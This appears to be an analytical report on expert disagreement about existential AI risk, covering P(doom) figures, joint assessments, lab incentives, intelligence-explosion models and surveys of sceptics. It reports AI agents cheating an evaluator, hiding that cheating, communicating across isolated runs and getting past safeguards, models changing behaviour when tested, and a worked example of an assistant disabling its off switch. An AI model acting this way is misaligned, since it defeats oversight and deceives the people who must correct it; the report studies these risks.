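In a recorded talk in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat from AI was "more than 50%", but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20 per cent.

The first figure is personal, based on Hinton's own view of the arguments. The second is socially adjusted, which means that he moved it towards what other informed people think. A simple way to make such an adjustment is a weighted average:

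adjusted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × others' estimate,

where w is the weight a person gives their own judgement. Hinton didn't describe a formula, but we can see what his figures would imply. If his own estimate was 50 per cent and he took other people's to be 5 per cent, an adjusted estimate of 10 per cent means that w was about 0.11, and one of 20 per cent means that it was about 0.33. He would be giving his own judgement between a ninth and a third of the total weight.

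Adjusting an estimate toward other experts' views makes sense for someone deciding what to believe or do. Hinton knows that other capable people have seen much the same evidence and are less worried, which gives him a reason to doubt his own conclusion. But collecting adjusted estimates is a poor way to find out whether experts agree, because each one already takes other experts' views into account.

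To see how large the effect can be, suppose each of the ten invented researchers from the beginning learns the group's mean and reports a figure halfway between it and their own.

| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal estimates | 0% | 5% | 16.3% | 80% |
| Adjusted estimates | 8.2% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 48.2% |

All ten researchers now report a risk above 8 per cent. A journalist would conclude that they all consider the risk substantial, although two of them privately put it at zero. The median has doubled without any new evidence because the others moved their answers towards a mean raised by the one researcher who answered 80 per cent. If most of the group were alarmed and a few were not, the same adjustment would make the group seem less alarmed than it was.

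People asked only for "your probability" could give an estimate that takes other people's estimates into account or one that doesn't. The 2022 forecasting tournament avoided some of this confusion by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of what others would answer. Interviewers could also reduce the confusion by asking people what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's estimate.

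### Why lists of P(doom) mislead

Reports differ on which event Hinton's lower figure refers to. The Guardian reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) that he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within thirty years. TechSpot quotes him giving the same range for AI systems taking over, with no time limit, and calling it "just a wild guess". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* gives the figure as 20 per cent for catastrophic outcomes within twenty years.

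An AI takeover that left people alive would count in the second case but not the first. Hinton could hold all three views only if he thought nearly every takeover would end in extinction, or if the figures were too rough for the difference to matter. The second explanation seems much more likely, since he told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

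Lists of P(doom) estimates show figures like these side by side, although people use the term for different outcomes. Several of the figures below come from Scribner.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
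| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |
| Neel Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |

Apart from Yampolskiy's, the figures look similar, but these people may not roughly agree, because Hinton's estimate covers three times as long as Hubinger's. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years would be about 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten, so Hubinger's figure would be at least 1.4 times as high and perhaps three times. The two estimates are close if both men expect nearly all the danger to come in the next few years, but we can't tell from the list whether they do.

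In its section on how AI might kill everyone, Scribner's article also charts results from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The tallest bar, at 21.5 per cent, is close to Musk's figure for doom, but the study's threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction.

These lists also leave out most sceptics. People who find the idea silly seldom calculate a probability for it, and LeCun's comparison with nuclear war doesn't include a number. The people listed are mostly famous or gave a figure striking enough for someone to record. The lists are useful for checking what a particular person said, but an average of their entries would be meaningless.

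### How joint reports handle the disagreement

Large groups of experts have also written assessments together. A joint report has room to explain the evidence at length, unlike a one-sentence statement. But its wording has to be acceptable to people who disagree, so the writers tend to describe the disagreement without estimating a probability.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback, while the independent writing team had full control of the content. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, or of anyone in the writing and advisory groups.

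Being named in the report is therefore not the same as signing a statement about extinction. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers, but so was Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its questions about extinction. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The report doesn't prove that a hundred experts fear extinction, or that they don't.

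The report can show which claims survived review by people with such different views. Bengio and colleagues separate risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. They consider a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

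According to Scribner, the February 2026 report concluded that AI systems at the time weren't capable of causing a loss of control. It was published five months before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. Because the conclusion doesn't cover later systems, people who expect a catastrophe from superhuman AI could accept it without changing their estimates.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI specifically to record what the panel (2026) calls "scientific consensus and disagreements" about AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN cannot approve or change their findings. The panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026.

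The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents had also communicated across test runs meant to stay separate and had tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In a passage quoted by Tucker and colleagues, it wrote that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood exists.

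Tucker and colleagues object that this passage only looks neutral, because it justifies concern about a contested danger even though corporate liability would be reason enough to act. The passage describes expert opinion accurately, but "some" and "others" could mean that the field is split evenly or 95 per cent to 5. It would have been more informative for governments if it had cited the AI Impacts survey, which had already measured something close to this split.

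The panel also addressed the missing estimate in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it declined to predict a severe loss of control but also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It was right not to infer safety from a lack of agreement about danger. But the release is more alarming than the passage on expert disagreement. It describes "the traditional model of safeguarding" as unravelling, a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, although the panel also cites wider research.

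The third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which periodically assesses the field, followed on 10 November 2026. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, summarises the report as finding that AI has "outrun both expectations and governance". LeCun and Hinton could both agree with that. Weak governance makes any danger harder to manage, but the finding doesn't establish how large the danger is.

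Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the three are not fully independent confirmations.

### Whether laboratory staff exaggerate or understate the danger

People who work for AI companies gave most of the September warnings, and critics suspect them of advertising, since a product that might end the world would seem powerful and so attract investors. Benthall's point about the timing fits this suspicion, as does Tucker and colleagues' view that companies present failures of oversight as startling behaviour by their models, which "serves to hype" them.

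The companies' lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If a company's leaders believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe, opposing audits is hard to excuse. Such opposition shows that the company doesn't act on the warnings, but its researchers may still believe them.

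Advertising is a poor explanation for what the researchers said. Coxon gave up a job and accused two employers of irresponsibility. Hubinger announced that Anthropic had no plan for its central safety problem, an admission unlikely to help market the company. Staff who spoke to Palisade insisted that their fears were sincere, and also said that the laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Their assurances prove little, since someone who was exaggerating would say the same, but giving up a job, as Coxon did, is stronger evidence of sincerity.

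Advertising could explain more of what chief executives say. But the desire to impress investors can't explain who signed in 2023, because Meta was also selling AI and its leaders didn't sign.

The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic also planned to warn investors in its public offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for either side, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to mention every danger it can think of, whether or not its managers worry about it.

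Employees might instead understate the risk, because their salaries and shares depend on the work continuing and because it is uncomfortable to believe that one's job might kill everybody. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Stopping now would be ruinous for a company with such commitments, although it could still call for tools that might slow everyone down later.

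Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, made a similar criticism. He said the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much the problem is one of coordination between rivals. If the danger is as great as they say, each could slow down on its own. The companies reply that a rival would overtake them, which may be true, but they also have an interest in believing it.

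The same person could have both biases. An executive might exaggerate how powerful the next model will be, which pleases investors, and understate the chance that their own company will lose control of it. The statements can't show which effect is larger. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff at each frontier company would help, because nobody could use their answers to promote a product or please a manager. Asking former staff who had sold their shares the same questions would show whether the financial interest matters.

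In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median on the extinction questions, so working for a company didn't seem to change estimates much. But "industry" covered many firms besides the frontier laboratories, and far more money is at stake now.

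## Whether superhuman systems built from existing parts would be dangerous

Someone who says that superhuman systems built from existing parts pose no existential risk could mean that nobody can build one, because combining trained models with search, memory and tools will never produce anything that outperforms people at most tasks. They could instead mean that such a system can be built but would be harmless. Experts could agree on the first claim without agreeing that the system would be harmless, since someone who thinks it is impossible to build may still think it would be very dangerous if it existed.

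Stuart Russell, for example, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced" because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand what was going on, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and AI Impacts based one of its questions on his argument that machines with badly specified goals would be dangerous.

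### The 76 per cent who doubted scaling

The main evidence that researchers agree such systems can't be built comes from a March 2025 report on the future of the field, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society. Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote AAAI (2025), which also includes a survey of the wider community with 475 responses. Two thirds of respondents worked in universities, 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. In the survey, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

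It isn't clear how many people that is, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. Gizmodo reported the result as "76% of 475 respondents", which would be about 361 people. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning ones, the number would be about 200.

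The question's wording only partly covers systems that join models with search, memory and tools. Scaling usually means using more computing power, more data and bigger models, which is how TechSpot paraphrased the question. Connecting a model to a search engine and a proof checker isn't scaling in this sense. But "current AI approaches" is broad enough to include such combinations, and some respondents may have thought the question asked whether anything like today's AI could get there.

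Other answers suggest that many respondents expected the missing part to be another known technique. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning. These methods use explicit rules and logic, and researchers have worked on them since the 1950s. About 77 per cent considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning.

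The panel listed as an unanswered question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods. In its chapter on AI with a physical body, it wrote that "we may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for human-level performance, and it saw no intrinsic obstacle to reaching or exceeding that level. So the 76 per cent is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would produce AGI, but much weaker evidence that they doubted combining existing parts could.

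It is not evidence that they thought AGI would be safe. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a notable minority in the same survey suggested halting AGI research until someone knows how to control such systems fully. The majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent, assuming that HLMI (machines that can do everything people do) exists. If the same share held that view in the survey where 76 per cent doubted that scaling leads to AGI, at least 34 per cent of that survey's respondents (76 + 58 − 100) must have held both views. The two surveys had different samples, so the 34 per cent illustrates the possible overlap and is not an estimate of it.

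### What assembled systems do in late 2026

The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when doubts about existing methods were easier to defend. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) still cited an Apple study in which the best reasoning models faltered as problems became more complex.

Today's AI agents are largely assemblies. A typical one is a trained language model running in a loop, in which it writes and executes code, looks things up, keeps notes and passes work to other agents. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had done by 2026:

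- It proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time.
- It moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
- It found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system's core, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

Another system built from existing parts carried out a whole research project, from generating ideas and running experiments to writing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues describe this as an early proof of concept and warn that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

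These systems still aren't superhuman at most tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel found in 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. Planning has improved since then, as agents now finish some research tasks that take experts days.

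This progress makes it much harder to argue that systems built from known parts will get stuck far below human ability. It doesn't prove the 76 per cent wrong, because they were talking about AGI, which nobody has clearly built, and because recent gains didn't come from scaling alone. Models have also learned from their own attempts at mathematics and coding problems, where a computer can check whether each attempt worked.

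### How far known methods could go

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that AI will stop improving at about human level. Their bar for superintelligence is well above outdoing people at most tasks. A system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

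Of their four routes to that level, scaling and collectives of agents depend most on things that already exist. For scaling, they start from three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have made each unit of computing about three times as useful. They multiply these to get about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion.

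Ability might grow much more slowly. If each step needs several times as much computing power as the last, even exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress. Growth in computing power could also stop, for example because companies can't keep spending 2.5 times as much every year.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together, because computers have advantages over brains. Engineers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and let thousands of copies share their experience directly.

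That is a reasonable argument about the number of researchers, but it doesn't settle how good they would be. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If today's methods can produce only mediocre researchers, making many copies of them may not be enough.

Genewein and colleagues conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", which is enough to cast doubt on any confident claim that such systems are impossible. Their paper is about how capable AI could become, so they say little about whether such systems would be dangerous.

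### LeCun's case for safety

Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument that superhuman AI would be harmless. It has three premises:

- Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans evolved as social animals that compete for status, but machines did not, and the most intelligent people are seldom the ones who most want power.
- Language models aren't the route to human-level AI.
- The systems that do reach that level can have fixed objectives and guardrails. They would predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that best meets objectives set by their designers, within limits they can't remove.

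In February 2025, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up" large language models (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he still expected superhuman AI to need a different design.

LeCun is an important source for the view that existing parts won't be enough to build superhuman systems, but his argument doesn't support the claim that superhuman systems built from those parts would be safe. The guardrails he describes belong to a future kind of machine that he wants the field to develop. If he is wrong about language models, and engineers reach superhuman ability by combining them with search and tools, the result would lack those guardrails, and only his premise about domination would still apply. LeCun has himself criticised language models as hard to control.

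### Why an ordinary goal could be enough

The standard reply, from Russell, is that an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. The AAAI panel makes the same argument in its chapter on ethics and safety.

Suppose an AI research assistant has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a project if it keeps running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that staff will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 90 per cent. An assistant that chooses actions only by how likely they are to finish the project will therefore disable the switch if it can, even if it has no desire to be in charge.

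LeCun's guardrails are meant to prevent this. If finishing the project is worth 1 point, designers could subtract more than 0.18 points for tampering with the switch, and the assistant would leave the switch alone. But tampering is hard to define. The assistant might persuade the staff to leave it on or start a copy of itself on another computer, and a penalty written only for the switch would cover neither. Designers can add rules against these too, but a system that plans better than they do may find options they didn't think of.

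The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents is a real example. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, and a test score was enough to motivate them. Tucker and colleagues blamed OpenAI for giving the agents a fixed goal and few rules. That is compatible with the reply to LeCun, which depends only on an ordinary goal and weak rules.

But the breach is only modest evidence about existential risk, because the agents were trying to get answers to a test and didn't try to gain power over people. The AAAI panel also overstates the general argument when it calls self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for almost any objective. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead, or has a small task and would probably get caught, may have little to gain from either. The argument is a reason to expect some capable systems to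 seek power, but it doesn't show how many would or whether they would succeed.

### Where a guarantee would go

In the kind of system LeCun proposes, one component would contain the fixed objectives and score each plan against them before the system acted. Designers could inspect and protect that component. A language model has no such component. Whatever goals it has depend on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet reliably read the goals from those numbers. This is why critics such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute care so much about the missing theory.

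A guarantee is even harder to give for a system made by joining parts, because different groups often build the parts. The AAAI panel lists as an open question whether engineers could design such systems in modules, with clear requirements for each one. Another is whether formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement, is "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

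Engineers can add safeguards to a system assembled from existing parts. They can limit which tools a model may use, have a second model check each action, and run the whole system in isolation. These measures can prevent many accidents by restricting what the system can do, but they don't guarantee what it will try to do. The Hugging Face agents got past some of these safeguards.

Checking is also getting harder as the number of agents grows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system as of autumn 2026. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, people review at most about one record in a million. That could be adequate if the monitors are very good, but they are also AI systems.

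Pistillo and colleagues report that tests before release have a different weakness, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned (to have goals their developers don't want). Pistillo and colleagues have reason to emphasise these failures because they work at Apollo Research, which specialises in such dangers. But much of their evidence comes from AI companies' own reports.

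A system without a safety guarantee isn't necessarily dangerous. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without fully understanding how they work, and made them much safer through experience. Learning from experience works when each failure harms a few people at most and when the system behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. A superhuman AI might meet neither condition. People who say such an AI would be harmless therefore need another reason for confidence, and LeCun bases his on a design that systems built from existing parts wouldn't have.

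### How existing systems might build stronger ones

Today's AI could help to build the superhuman system, so engineers might not have to assemble it themselves. Chan and colleagues examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Bengio and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had also worked on the AAAI panel's report.

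They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements, which can happen without new chips. As AI systems get better at research, they act like a larger and faster research staff. They then produce better AI systems, which increase research capacity again.

Some of this work would involve combining existing parts more cleverly. Forethought, a research organisation, lists better "scaffolding around AI systems", meaning the programs and tools around a model, among the software improvements that could drive such an explosion. It also lists new architectures, training methods and data. A new architecture would be a new part, so the final system might have little in common with the ones that began the process.

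Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's less capable AI.

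A huge workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues represent both effects in one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra labour helps more. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

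The values come from historical data on three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

The result depends heavily on r. If β were 1.75, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take longer than the last, with the ninth taking about two and a half years. The data don't rule this out, since 0.8 lies within the 90 per cent credible intervals for two of the three research areas. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have needed that extra power.

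The forecast of a tenfold speed-up also assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else holds it back. Chan and colleagues name several possible obstacles:

- Researchers need computing power for experiments. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion.
- The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in coding and mathematics, but subjects such as biology may need slow experiments in the real world.
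- AI may remain unable to do some research tasks, and nobody has good data on which ones.
- A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the process already sustains itself. They calculate that for this to happen, each one-point improvement on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since companies introduced coding agents is 9 per cent. On this evidence the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger.

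They also consider that AI might rapidly get better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. The result could be a system that excels at programming AI but can't run a factory or deceive a government. It is doubtful that such a system would count as superhuman at most tasks or be able to disempower humanity.

The measurements depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as "patchy, voluntary releases". An outsider can't easily tell how difficult that work was or how much of it mattered.

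Chan and colleagues think an explosion would make loss of control more likely. As people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them. An AI with harmful goals could corrupt the training of its successors or escape onto computers its developers don't control. At the extreme, they write, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. But AI could also speed up safety research, or become superhuman in a few subjects long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

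They give no probability for any of this, so readers can't tell from their paper how large the risk is. Some reporting made an intelligence explosion sound more certain than it is. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" one, though Olson also reported in the same article that the authors consider it far from certain.

A loss of control may not require an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger could begin now, as companies let AI agents do more of the research and check one another's work. A misaligned agent could train a more capable successor with the same flaw and interfere with the tests that might reveal that flaw. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to release, so they can interrupt this process if they notice it.

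### The surveys that come closest

No survey has put the exact scenario to researchers. Each of the closest ones leaves out something important.

| Question | Built from existing parts? | How capable? | What harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published 2025 | Partly ("current AI approaches") | Asks whether AGI would result | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Not specified | Better and cheaper than people at every task | "Extremely bad", such as extinction |
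| Forecasting tournament follow-up, 2022 | Not specified | AGI by 2070 | Extinction |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | Not specified, but must exist by 2030 | Matches or surpasses the best humans | Death of more than a tenth of humanity |

The expert panel's question is probably the closest to this section's question. The median answer was 10 per cent, but most of the experts weren't AI researchers and the question left out disempowerment. The AI Impacts question went to AI researchers, but most of them were imagining machines decades away. Field and colleagues' 25 interviews covered existing methods, but the interviewers didn't ask for probabilities.

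None of these results suggests that experts agree a superhuman system would be harmless. The results can't rule out that experts are more confident that systems built from existing parts would be safe, but the answers show no sign of this.

Two survey questions could measure whether experts think superhuman systems built from existing parts would be dangerous. The first would ask how likely it is that by 2035 someone will combine components known today into a system that outperforms people at most tasks. The second would ask how likely such a system, if built, would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A randomly chosen half of respondents could instead answer the second question about a system with a completely new design. If researchers think familiar components are safer, the half asked about them should give lower probabilities.

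## What separates researchers who expect danger from those who do not

Researchers who fear superhuman AI and researchers who don't have mostly seen the same systems, and people on both sides have helped build them. The two sides may disagree because the sceptics don't know the arguments, because the sides expect different things to happen in the next few years, or because they start from different assumptions about how the world works. A survey and an eight-week debate tested these explanations.

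### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field emailed 1,090 people to find out what explains low concern about AI risk. Most had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. About 10 per cent, or 111 people, responded. The 2025 paper does not give the survey dates, but one of the texts it used was published in June 2024, so the responses are no older than that.

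Participants rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field drew the statements from objections researchers raised in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews. AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table shows each group's average agreement with six of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

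| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
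| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would always work, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", believe that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should be concerned.

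The two outlooks are clusters of answers that went together in Field's survey rather than separate groups of people, and many participants took something from both. Since 77 per cent (78 in the abstract) thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, at least 20 per cent must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because someone can find the public debate exaggerated and still want engineers to worry.

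"Instrumental convergence" is the idea behind Russell's argument, that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. In the survey, 21 per cent said they knew the concept well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract's figure of only 21 per cent who had heard of it is therefore too low. At least 37 per cent had, and probably more, since some of the 63 per cent may have known the name.

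People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the participants agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, more than twice the share who knew the term well. 43 per cent were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a textbook name for training a model to minimize errors on its training data.

### Which comes first

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The least concerned participants did know the least about it, but the link is weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, explaining about 5 per cent of the variation. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15 per cent thought we can always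 turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Much of this correlation may come from a few safety researchers, probably seven, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. They know the terms because of their work, and they are worried. Including them would produce some correlation between knowledge and worry even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else.

Low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, or both could come from a belief that AGI is far away. In the survey, 42 per cent agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about, and people who think so have no reason to be afraid or to study the subject.

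The survey included an experiment to test whether reading a warning about AI makes people more concerned. Participants were randomly assigned one of four short texts to read and then gave the same ratings again. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison text was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

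Only 87 people reached that stage, or about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that one good explanation would change sceptics' minds. The newcomers at Nate Soares's Harvard talk changed their views much more, but they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an extended discussion between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in April and May 2023. The researchers' employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, had run the 2022 tournament, and the project responded to critics who blamed the tournament's lack of agreement on thin discussion and weak advocates. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament.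 The worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

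The sceptics and the worried group hardly changed their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, not anything the sceptics had said. The strict definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so disempowerment alone wouldn't count. The groups were also far apart on a milder question, whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, with medians of 1 per cent for the sceptics and 32 per cent for the worried group.

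At the end of the collaboration, participants on each side could list most of the other side's best arguments, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as evidence that ignorance wasn't the main problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list was missing its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. So the sceptics may have learned the individual arguments without taking in the outlook behind them.

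Still, lack of exposure is a poor explanation for these sceptics' views after 80 hours. It could better explain the views of the typical researcher in Field's survey, who had never looked into the subject. The institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, and they may have been the hardest to persuade.

This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

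### Why the answers in 2030 may settle little

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, we would soon know which was right. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's minds about the risk, and made forecasts for the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

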